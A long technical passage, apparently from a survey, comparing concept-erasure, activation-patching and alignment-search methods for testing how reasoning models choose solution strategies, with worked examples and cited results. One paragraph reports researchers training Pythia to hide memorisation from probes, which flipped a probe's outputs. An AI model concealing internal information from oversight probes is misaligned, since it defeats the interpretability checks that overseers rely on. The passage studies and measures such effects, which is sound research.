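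The sample must also be large, because with only a few hundred states of 3,584 numbers each, the fraction in the formula can fit the training labels perfectly and still fail on new states. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens to fit their erasers for language models.

### The methods compared on BERT

In 2025, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran three of Elazar and colleagues' BERT experiments with all three methods, keeping both controls, random removal and restored labels. The intact model's accuracy was 94.12%. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions:

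| Property | Method | Directions | After removal | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | Iterative projection | 779 | 8.74 | 4.67 | 87.06 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 96.75 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82 | 93.71 | 96.58 |
| Part of speech, fine | Iterative projection | 765 | 14.60 | 4.86 | 92.23 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 96.81 |
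| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96 | 94.01 | 96.83 |
| Part of speech, coarse | Iterative projection | 240 | 72.95 | 90.21 | 96.56 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 96.80 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18 | 93.95 | 96.79 |

The study counts one direction per class for mean projection and LEACE, although at most 40, 44 and 11 of these can be independent.

Removing grammatical relations with iterative projection appeared to destroy BERT's ability to predict words. Removing them with LEACE lowered accuracy by only 7.3 points, so nearly all of the earlier drop was damage from the projection itself. Both newer methods still did more harm than random removal for every property, and restoring the labels recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. The same pattern held with the target word hidden from BERT. Accuracy was 56.98% before any removal, between 37.60% and 50.44% after LEACE, and above 56.5% after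 the matching random removals.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues consider mean projection and LEACE highly comparable and recommend starting with mean projection because it takes less computation. They also warn that a few outliers can shift the class means and misdirect the projection. But the two methods gave different estimates of how much BERT depends on each property. Mean projection caused about twice as large a drop as LEACE for grammatical relations (14.6 against 7.3 points) and coarse part of speech (7.3 against 3.9). This may be because mean projection also deletes information that merely correlates with the property, as in the two-dimensional example.

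The random control also changed the states less than the real edits did. In the runs with hidden words, the average cosine similarity between states before and after the edit, where 1 means an unchanged direction, was at least 0.97 for random removal and 0.86 to 0.93 for LEACE. Some of the difference in accuracy could therefore reflect the size of the edit. The published results come from single runs on one model, and none of the properties resembles a strategy that governs a whole solution.

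### What non-linear readers can recover

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that a language model's output layer can use information that linear probes cannot find, even though the layer is linear up to its last step. They call a representation log-linearly guarded when no log-linear model, such as a linear probe that outputs probabilities, can use it to predict the erased property. Choosing the highest of several linear scores is not a linear operation, so the choice can reveal the erased property even when the representation is guarded.

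Suppose dynamic programming states lie at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and greedy states at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Both strategies have mean zero, so LEACE changes nothing. Suppose also that an output layer chooses among four tokens whose output vectors point to the four corners. Each state gives the highest score to the token for its own corner, so the chosen token reveals the strategy. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the choice cannot leak the property in this way when there are only two possible outputs. That result does not apply to a student, which chooses from thousands of tokens.

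The researchers tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies, after erasing gender from the representations. Classifiers with four to eight outputs recovered gender almost perfectly, but they had been trained to reveal it. The result shows that such classifiers exist, but it doesn't show that a student's existing layers contain one.

Training on an ordinary task can also bring back some of the erased information. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from representations of similar biographies, which reduced the gap between women and men in a profession classifier's success rate from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations, still only to predict professions, raised the gap to 0.158.

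Such a result is possible because classes with equal means over the whole dataset can have different means within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes the overall condition from a stricter one that applies within each group of the main task. In the coin student, dynamic programming might lie on the positive side for coin problems and on the negative side for stamp problems. The overall means could then match, but a later layer that has access to the problem type could still identify the strategy. An experimenter should therefore test the erasure separately on each problem type.

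A variant that uses each state's correct label subtracts from the state the difference between its class mean and the overall mean, which is the same as regressing out the labels. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that this can increase the information available to non-linear readers. Suppose greedy states are equally often at 0 and 4, while dynamic programming states are at 0 a quarter of the time and at 4 otherwise. With balanced classes, the edit moves greedy states up by 0.5 and dynamic programming states down by 0.5. Both means are now 2.5, but every greedy state lies at 0.5 or 4.5 and every dynamic programming state at −0.5 or 3.5. A non-linear reader can therefore identify the strategy every time, which was impossible before the edit.

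### What later layers can rebuild

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) found that a signal removed at one layer of Pythia-70M partly recovered by a later layer. Their probe distinguished memorised passages from unmemorised paraphrases. To correct for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained to tell two sets of unmemorised paraphrases apart. Projecting the first probe's direction out of the hidden states at layer 4 reduced the corrected score there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal had partly recovered by layer 6. They removed only one probe direction and did not use LEACE, so some linear information may have remained for later layers to build on.

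After researchers in the same study trained the model to hide memorisation from probes, a new probe at the deepest layer misclassified every held-out passage. Reversing its answers would have given 100% accuracy. When checking an erasure with two strategies, an experimenter should therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and compare it with the same figure for shuffled labels.

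To keep later layers from rebuilding erased information, Belrose and colleagues erase it at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. Because each edit changes the states that later layers receive, they fit the erasers in order, running the edited states through to the next layer before fitting the eraser there. Early versions made the hidden states in some models grow without limit, because LEACE can lengthen a state. Blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which cannot lengthen a state, solved this.

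Belrose and colleagues used scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from two families of language models. For LLaMA-7B, scrubbing raised the next-token loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. SAL, which ignores correlations between coordinates as mean projection does, raised it to 3.24. They conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance.

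LEACE may also have exaggerated how much the models rely on part-of-speech information. Scrubbing with it raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57 for Pythia-6.9B and from 0.62 to 3.20 for Pythia-12B. A predictor that uses only token frequencies has a loss of 2.66 on the same text. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model worse than that, so the scrubbing must have caused other damage. Small edits at each layer can therefore add up to a large change.

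### Erasing a value or setting another

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared interventions that nullify a property with interventions that set it to another value. They used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. The target property was whether the subject is singular or plural. They also tracked the grammatical number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys", which an ideal intervention would leave unchanged.

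Separately trained probes measured two qualities. Completeness, $C$, is how closely the probe's output for the target property matches the intended result, which is certainty about the new value or, for nullification, equal probabilities for both values. Selectivity, $S$, is how little the output for the other property changes. (This is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe with a control task.) Reliability is their harmonic mean,

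$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S},$$

which is low if either quality is low. These are the results at the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Sets the other value, linear | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Sets the other value, non-linear | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| Iterative projection | Nullifies, linear | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
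| RLACE | Nullifies, linear | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as iterative projection but pushes each state across their boundaries, so its advantage over iterative projection cannot come from better directions. It also had the clearest effect on behaviour. BERT normally chose the correct verb form in 98.62% of cases, and most settings of AlterRep reduced this almost to zero. However, no method did well at every layer. Non-linear methods that set the concept to its other value were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

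Canby and colleagues conclude that nullification may be an unsuitable way to test for causal use. They suggest that the problem is the idea itself, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so a nullified state corresponds to no real input.

Canby and colleagues' comparison is less even than they claim, because nullification has a much narrower target. Suppose a probe outputs $\sigma(10z)$ for a state at distance $z$ from its boundary, and each intervention misses its target by 0.2. A nullified state then lies at 0.2 instead of 0, where the probe returns 0.88 and completeness is only 0.24. An intervention that aims for 1 and reaches 0.8 still scores above 0.99. Low completeness can therefore result from a small error and a steep probe. Canby and colleagues also did not test LEACE, whose guarantee concerns newly trained linear probes, not the outputs of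 existing ones.

Their objection still matters for strategies. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of model behaviour, applies LEACE only to data where 0 means that something, such as a symptom, is absent. The theorem doesn't require this restriction, but the restriction makes the result easier to interpret. At the end of a coin problem, a neutral state has a plausible meaning, since the student may not yet favour either strategy. Halfway through a table, a neutral state has no meaning because every solution is already following some procedure. Erasure is therefore better suited to testing how a strategy is selected than how it is executed. For execution, switching to the other strategy gives a clearer prediction.

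### Reading the strategy back from the text

BERT makes its prediction in one pass, whereas a student model takes its own earlier output as input. So even if an eraser removes the strategy from a hidden state, the student can infer it again at the next position from the text already written.

The text alone can carry most of the information about which reasoning operation a passage uses. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compared probes on hidden states with classifiers given only the text. Across three models, the probes' AUROC was only 0.041 to 0.097 higher. *REDaCT* (2026) describes a related problem in making reasoning models forget information, where the information targeted for removal leaks into the model's written reasoning. Its method finds the leak, suppresses that part of the text and regenerates the rest.

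An experimenter can erase strategy information in three ways, which differ in where the edit applies and who controls the text. A limited search found no study that compares them.

**Erasing at the prompt only.** The experimenter edits the student's representations at the problem's tokens, and the student then writes its solution without further edits. This tests whether the erased information helped the student select a strategy. If it did, the student should respond less to the cue, as in the earlier example with stamps and coins. The experiment provides little evidence about how the student executes a strategy, because the student can still follow the text it has already written.

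A null result is hard to interpret because the model may still have access to the erased information elsewhere. If the experimenter edits the output of layer 14, later positions still attend to unedited states from the problem in layers 1 to 14. The model can then recompute its choice of strategy as it begins to write. Scrubbing the problem's positions at every layer prevents this for linearly encoded information.

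Erasing linearly readable strategy information from the problem and every later position, while the student still writes its own text, tests whether the student needs that information at any stage. However, this test does not separate choosing a strategy from carrying it out. After the first token that differs from the intact run, later differences may only be consequences of earlier ones.

The risk of damage is also greater, because a 1,000-token solution receives 1,000 edits at each edited layer. The random control needs the same number of edits at the same positions. An eraser fitted at the ends of lines is not guaranteed to work at other positions. If the teacher's dynamic programming solutions always mention tables, the eraser will also remove information about that vocabulary. The result would be informative if the student started a table and then filled it in by taking the largest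 coin, because its steps would have changed in a meaningful way, but not if it wrote nonsense.

**Erasing with the text held fixed.** The experimenter gives the intact and the edited student the same partial solution and compares their probabilities for the next token. If $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $y_t$ is the correct next token, the effect is

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{erased}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

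This tests execution without the errors that build up when the two runs write different text. With coins 1, 3 and 4, the partial solution could be a correct table for amounts 1 to 5, followed by "$f(6)=$". The intact student should continue with 2. If the erasure moves probability from 2 to 3, the greedy answer, the student was using the edited states to carry out dynamic programming. If the probability spreads over many numbers, the edit has probably damaged the calculation more generally. If nothing changes, the student can continue from the written table without the erased information.

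Fixed text can also help explain the effect of erasing at the prompt. Suppose that this erasure changes which strategy the student chooses when it writes freely, but leaves $\Delta_t$ near zero when the text already follows one strategy. Then the information in the prompt affects which strategy the student chooses, but the written solution is enough for the student to continue with that strategy.

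## Activation patching between strategy clusters

Activation patching replaces strategy information instead of deleting it. The experimenter takes a hidden state from a run in which the student followed one strategy and inserts it into a run in which the student would normally follow another. This allows a more specific prediction than erasure does. If the student uses the strategy information, erasing it should impair the student in some way, whereas patching a state from a dynamic programming run into a greedy run should make the student solve the problem by dynamic programming.

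### One patched run

Take the student that learned to use dynamic programming for stamps and greedy for coins. The experimenter writes two prompts with the values 1, 7 and 10 and the amount 14. They differ only in the word "stamps" or "coins". The student usually answers 2 on the stamp prompt and 5 on the coin prompt. One patched run then has four steps:

1. The student solves the stamp prompt by dynamic programming, and the experimenter saves its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after layer 14. This run is the donor.
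2. The student reads the coin prompt, the recipient, up to its last token.
3. The experimenter replaces the hidden state there, again after layer 14, with the donor's. Layers 15 to 28 compute the next token from the new state.
4. The student writes the rest of its solution without further edits.

If the student builds a table and answers "two coins", the inserted state has changed the student's strategy. If it answers "two stamps", the state has also carried over the cue. An explicit instruction such as "use a table" would be a worse cue, because the inserted state might carry the instruction, which the student would then follow.

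Both unpatched runs should work as intended, because otherwise there is no clear behavior for the patch to change. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) keeps only examples that the model answers correctly before patching. For strategies, the experimenter would keep pairs in which the donor and the recipient each carry out their own strategy correctly.

The closest published experiment patches hidden states from step-by-step reasoning into a prompt that asks for an immediate answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave two models the 1,319 GSM8K test problems under two prompts, one asking for a step-by-step solution and the other for only the answer. They saved the hidden state of every token in the step-by-step solution and inserted these states, one at a time, at the last token of the answer-only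 prompt. Without patching, LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with the step-by-step prompt and 8.7% with the answer-only prompt. For 99.5% of problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because 180 tokens and 16 layers would give 2,880 attempts at each problem. Depending on the layer, between 18.2% and 32.7% of individual patches succeeded, which is still well above 8.7%.

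### Three edits and what they move

The experimenter can insert the whole donor state, insert only part of it, or add an average difference between the clusters. Let $h_D$ be the donor's state, from a dynamic programming run, and $h_G$ the recipient's, from a greedy run. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span a strategy subspace, such as the direction between the two cluster means. The three edits are

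$$h' = h_D,$$

$$h' = h_G + UU^\top(h_D-h_G),$$

$$h' = h_G + \alpha(\mu_D-\mu_G).$$

In the last formula, $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $\mu_D-\mu_G$ is the steering vector.

Suppose a state has three coordinates: the strategy (on average 5 for dynamic programming and 1 for greedy), the amount in the problem, and the layout (1 for a table, 0 for a list). The recipient is at $(2, 14, 0)$. One donor comes from the same problem and is at $(5, 14, 1)$. Another comes from a problem with the amount 15 and is at $(4, 15, 1)$. The clusters contain the same problems, so their mean amounts are equal, and the difference between the cluster means is $(4, 0, 1)$.

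| Edit | Donor | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | Same problem | (5, 14, 1) |
| Whole state | Other problem | (4, 15, 1) |
| Strategy coordinate only | Other problem | (4, 14, 0) |
| Mean difference, $\alpha=1$ | None | (6, 14, 1) |

Patching the whole state transfers everything it encodes. If the donor comes from the same problem, the amount stays correct, but the layout changes along with the strategy. The subspace patch changes only the strategy, provided that $U$ isolates strategy. If the experimenter took $U$ from a probe that relied partly on layout, the patch would transfer layout too.

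Adding the mean difference doesn't require a donor for each run, but it shifts every state by the same amount. Here the shift is 4, so the recipient overshoots to 6, and a state already at 5 would go to 9. Adding the mean difference also shifts whatever else differs between the clusters, such as the layout or the mix of problems.

Researchers use several versions of the mean difference. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) notes that when matched counterexamples are unavailable, a common heuristic subtracts the mean of the full dataset. With two strategies this gives the same direction at a different length. If a share $q$ of the states come from dynamic programming, then

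$$\mu_D-\mu = (1-q)(\mu_D-\mu_G),$$

so at $q=0.9$ the vector is a tenth as long. With more than two strategies, the direction changes as well.

Other versions are meant to remove the content of the problems. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) subtracts a direct state from a deliberative state for each problem before averaging. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) selects stable positions in the text and projects a content subspace out of the states at those positions. Neither step removes wording that always accompanies a strategy.

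A steering vector can also fail because the strategy doesn't suit the problem. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026), steering states away from a cluster associated with step-by-step bookkeeping made a model use the arithmetic series formula where it had previously tallied the terms. But no steering made it add 61 consecutive integers one at a time, which the paper attributes to the near absence of such solutions from training text. A null result is therefore most informative on problems where the model sometimes uses each strategy without steering.

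### Where to insert the state

A patch at the end of the prompt tests strategy selection. The layer matters as much as the position, because a state inserted after the last layer can directly change only the first token of the solution. Yet patches worked best at the last layer for Qwen 2.5 7B, the other model that Mehrafarin and colleagues tested. At that layer, 35.3% of patches led to the correct answer, compared with 19.8% of problems answered correctly without a patch. When these patches succeeded, changing the first token was evidently enough to lead the model to a correct solution.

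If a patched activation makes the model write "Let" where it would have written "Take", that word alone may be enough to change the strategy in the rest of the solution. The experimenter can check this by writing the donor's first token into the recipient's solution without patching anything. If that changes the strategy just as often, the experiment shows only that the patch affects one word. Patches in middle layers can also affect later positions directly, through attention.

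Another option is to patch at the first branching step, where the two solutions diverge. Before this step, two runs on the same prompt have identical states, so a patch between them would do nothing. After it, the recipient's text is already greedy, so a dynamic programming state inserted after "Take the largest coin" conflicts with the text. If the student then abandons the greedy solution, the inserted state had more influence than the text, but if it continues, it may have followed the text.

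Steering studies often record states shortly before the target behaviour, which reduces the influence of the words that signal it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), for instance, allows recording at positions a fixed offset before the ends of sentences.

Patching every token is harder to interpret. If the experimenter replaced the full output of layer 14 at every position, the later layers would repeat the donor run's computation, and the student would write the donor's next token whether or not the states contained a strategy variable. The two solutions also have different lengths, so there is no natural way to match their tokens. Experimenters who edit every position therefore usually add a fixed vector, as Sahoo and colleagues did. The vector acts throughout the solution, so its effect on which strategy the student chooses is mixed with its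 effect on how the student carries that strategy out.

A single edit followed by free generation separates the two better. Liu and Chen (2026) did this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a model that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They changed four dimensions of its 192-dimensional state once, and the model then predicted 12 further steps that fitted the altered velocity. The effect quickly spread to the rest of the state, so editing the four dimensions could change the predicted motion even though they did not fully describe it. A strategy subspace could likewise start a new procedure without containing everything the student needs to execute it.

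### Whose state to insert

A donor from the same problem isolates the strategy best, but it may also contain the answer. If the donor state comes from the end of a dynamic programming solution, the student may answer 2 only because that state encodes "2". Donor states from before the calculation avoid most of this leakage, though a student might work out a small answer before writing anything.

Using a donor from another problem distinguishes the two possibilities. With coin values 1, 5 and 8 and the amount 15, dynamic programming gives three coins and greedy gives four. If a state from the dynamic programming run carries only the strategy, inserting it into the problem with values 1, 7 and 10 and the amount 14 should produce the answer 2, which is neither of the donor's answers. An answer of 3 would suggest that the patch transferred the donor's result, and 5 would suggest that it had no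 effect.

Patching generally works less well when the activations come from a different problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) inserted activations from step-by-step runs into selected attention heads on 32 word problems. Activations from another problem still moved the model's output towards the step-by-step reference, but less than activations from the same problem did. The paper infers that the heads encode partly reusable patterns, which is plausible, but 32 problems is a small sample.

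*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports a sharper contrast on 25 tasks. For each question, the researchers averaged the states whose patches had led to the correct answer and subtracted half the average of those whose patches had failed. They then rotated the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along this direction, without changing its length. This raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they instead used a single direction for each task, averaged over all its questions, accuracy stayed at 46%.

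The directions were therefore specific to their questions. They may even have contained the answers, since the researchers had used the correct answers to sort the states. But the failure of the task average is weak evidence against a general reasoning direction. A full rotation preserves only the state's length, so rotating the state to the averaged direction also erased any information it held about the question. The researchers did this at layer 29 of 32, which left few layers to recover that information. A subspace patch or a small added vector would have been a fairer test.

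### Controls for a strategy patch

A patch can change a solution simply because it disturbs the student. Four controls help to rule this out:

- **A donor with the same strategy.** A greedy state from another run goes into a greedy run. The wording and the numbers may change, but the student should remain greedy.
- **Random directions of equal size.** The experimenter moves the state equally far in an arbitrary direction.
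- **A subspace fitted to shuffled labels.** As in a control task for a probe, the experimenter repeats the whole search after assigning the strategy labels at random.
- **An unrelated task.** The same edit on a question about geography should leave the answer alone.

A random control of "equal size" can match either the length of the donor state or the size of the change it makes. Mehrafarin and colleagues matched length. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of those patches still led to the correct answer, so the content of the state mattered for most of the successes but not for about a fifth of them. A random vector of the same length can still change the recipient state by a different amount than the donor does. For example, if the donor and recipient states have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, they lie 0.63 apart,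 while a random vector of length 1 lies about 1.41 from the recipient. A random edit that moves the recipient state by 0.63 would be a closer match.

Liu and Chen compared their patches with no edit, random edits and edits meant for a different target. In the same model, patches that changed an object's velocity passed the tests of specificity, but patches that changed its position failed them.

### Learning the subspace

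Cluster means and probes find directions along which activations differ between strategies. Distributed alignment search instead looks for directions along which replacing the activations changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is an explicit algorithm with named variables. For the coin student, the algorithm could have a variable $S$ for the strategy and return the number of coins that strategy uses.

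The method rotates the hidden state with an orthogonal matrix $Q$ and assigns the first $k$ rotated coordinates to $S$. If $M$ is a diagonal matrix with ones in those $k$ places and zeros elsewhere, the patch is

$$h' = Q^\top\big[M\,Q\,h_D + (I-M)\,Q\,h_G\big].$$

This is the subspace patch from before, with the first $k$ rows of $Q$ as the directions in $U$. The algorithm determines the target. For the amount 14, the target is 2 when $S$ is set to dynamic programming and 5 when it is set to greedy. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to make the target more probable after the patch, while the student's weights stay frozen. For long solutions, it is easier to train on the first tokens that distinguish the strategies than on the final answer.

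Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the model's output matches the algorithm's. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means every tested intervention has the same effect in the model as in the algorithm. The score should come from new pairs of problems because $Q$ has many parameters. The experimenter also has to choose $k$. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate $k$ and keeps the best, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns $k$ along with the rotation.

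Even a subspace with a perfect score may not represent the variable itself. The paper that introduced the method, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, but that could be decomposed into representations of the words themselves. Similarly, a subspace for $S$ could encode which coins the problem uses, if the coins always determined the strategy.

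### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can have exactly the predicted effect along a direction that the model does not use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. From an input $x$ it computes three hidden values and then an output:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

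The output does not depend on $h_1$, although $h_1$ varies with the input. It depends on $h_2$, but $h_2$ is always 0 in normal runs. Only $h_3$ carries the number to the output.

Let the recipient have $x=1$, with the state $(1,0,1)$, and the donor $x=5$, with the state $(5,0,5)$. Now patch along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$. The donor's projection on $v$ is $5/\sqrt2$ and the recipient's is $1/\sqrt2$, so the patched state is

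$$(1,0,1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (3,2,1),$$

and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the donor's number. Here are the other possible patches for comparison:

| What the patch replaces | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

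The patch along $v$ takes the difference between the inputs in $h_1$ and adds half of it to $h_2$, where it affects the output. No input produces a state like $(3,2,1)$. In a student, $h_1$ could be leftover information about the strategy that no later layer uses, and $h_2$ could be a direction that would make the student produce a table but is never normally activated. Patching along their combination would switch the strategy, even though neither normally affects which strategy the student chooses.

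Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when it had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction inside a feed-forward network and another in the hidden state after the same layer. Both were supposed to encode which name comes first in the sentence. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above that it reverses.

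| Location | Learned direction | Without its unread part | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the feed-forward network | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Hidden state | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Inside the feed-forward network, most of the direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part that the network's output matrix maps to zero. That matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Replacing all of the feed-forward network's activity slightly strengthened the prediction of the correct name. The direction in the hidden state passed the same checks, although there the removed part was the one not used by the three attention heads mainly responsible for copying the name. Overfitting does not explain the difference, since the researchers tested on new names and sentence templates. They also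 found effective directions after replacing the feed-forward weights with random numbers.

One recommendation is to search in the hidden state, because every update at a token position has to pass through it. This makes strategy patches on hidden states safer than patches inside a feed-forward network. But a whole solution doesn't have to pass through the state at one position, since later positions can attend to other tokens in the prompt.

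### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They argue that real representations will often have components that later layers ignore, because nothing prevents a network's states from varying along those directions. To show this, they applied the test for an unread part to $h_3$, the direction that carries the number in the small network. The direction $(0,0,1)$ splits into an unread part $(0,-0.4,0.8)$ and a remainder $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the full effect, so the test would wrongly reject $h_3$.

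This calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length. Contrary to what Wu and colleagues say, rescaling it to length 1 would not make the problem worse. The rescaled remainder is $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, and patching along it gives 5, the full effect. Their broader point still holds, because the test cannot identify the misleading direction $v$ with or without rescaling. Without rescaling, $v$ keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than $h_3$ keeps, and with rescaling both keep all of it.

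Wu and colleagues consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The feed-forward direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a task, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the choice. In their second experiment, on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may implement only the trivial algorithm "return the donor's answer". That objection is sound, and it applies equally to a strategy subspace fitted to a few problems with donors that already contain the answer.

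The two groups agree on most of the measurements. In Wu and colleagues' own runs, interchange accuracy was 70% for the direction in the hidden state and 4% for the one in the feed-forward network. They disagree about whether a pathway that becomes active only under a patch belongs in the explanation of the model. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the small network the answer depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can make $v$ look like the real variable. The question of causal use is simpler, because a pathway that is inactive in normal runs cannot be how the student normally chooses its strategy, even if it is informative about the network's geometry.

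### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which is linear. Because a student might encode its strategy non-linearly, the rotation can be replaced with a reversible map $\phi$ that transforms the state, after which some coordinates are exchanged and the state is transformed back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions and with no limit on $\phi$, some map makes any network match any algorithm for its task perfectly, so a match is no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

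The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. The proof works because a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify both inputs from their states, compute what the algorithm would return after the exchange, and produce a state that makes the network give that output.

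On the two-name task, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy by fitting a non-linear map to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

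Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem does not guarantee that a map will work on unseen inputs. But they measured these accuracies on held-out data, so an ordinary test set is not enough to rule out a spurious map. A study of strategies should also run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the student and with a deliberately wrong algorithm, and it should prefer a linear subspace with few dimensions. This restriction assumes that the strategy is encoded linearly, so a failed search might only mean that this assumption is false. The restriction is still a reasonable first choice for clusters that are already linearly separable.

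### From possible control to normal use

A patch that passes the controls shows that the state can determine the student's strategy, because patching in a dynamic programming state makes the student use dynamic programming on its current problem. Whether the state normally determines the strategy depends on how much it mediates the student's choice when nothing is patched.

The cue offers a way to measure this. As before, the student uses dynamic programming on 10% of coin prompts and 90% of stamp prompts. If patching the strategy subspace from stamp runs into coin runs raises the share from 10% to 60%, the subspace can reproduce

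$$\frac{60-10}{90-10} = 62.5\%$$

of the cue's effect, using values that the student itself produces. The reverse patch asks whether the cue still works without it. If stamp runs with coin values stay at 90%, the student has another route to the same choice.

These swaps do not rule out the subspace illusion. In the number-copying network, the reverse patch along $v$ turns $(5,0,5)$ into $(3,-2,5)$ and the output into 1, so $v$ appears necessary as well as sufficient. The illusion is detectable because the part of $v$ that varies between inputs is not the part that affects the output. In a student, the direction in which states differ before the first line should also be the direction to which the later layers respond. The experimenter can measure that response with the gradient of the log-odds of starting a table.

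Makelov and colleagues found that their direction in the hidden state separated the two kinds of sentence. Its cosine similarity to the gradient of the name-copying heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also traced which earlier attention heads write to it. Similar evidence for a strategy direction would show which components write to it and which read from it. The direction would still need testing on ordinary prompts, because a student may rely on it when a word like "stamps" determines the choice of strategy and on something else when there is no such cue.

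## What interventions have found in distilled reasoning models

Researchers have edited the hidden states or weights of several distilled reasoning models, and some of these edits change the models' solutions predictably. Most of the edits target behaviours that last a sentence or two, such as checking a result, and few target the procedure a whole solution follows.

### Steering backtracking

In 2025, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* examined three of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers collected solutions to 500 tasks in ten categories and had GPT-4o label the passages by function. A passage could derive a conclusion, express uncertainty, test an example or backtrack, which means abandoning the current approach and trying another. The distilled models wrote nearly twice as many sentences per task as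 the comparison models (27.6 against 14.4) and devoted a larger share of them to backtracking and uncertainty.

For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the hidden states over passages with that label, starting one token before each passage, and subtracted the average over the full dataset. They rescaled the resulting vector to the length of an average hidden state. Using gradients, they estimated which layer would let the vector most affect the next token, and chose layer 12 for the 8-billion-parameter student. When they steered the students on 50 new tasks, adding a vector made its behaviour more frequent and subtracting it made the behaviour less frequent.

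Opposite edits would be unlikely to have opposite effects if they only disturbed the model. But the evaluation doesn't include random directions of the same length for comparison, and it measures how much of the text shows each behaviour, not whether the answers improve.

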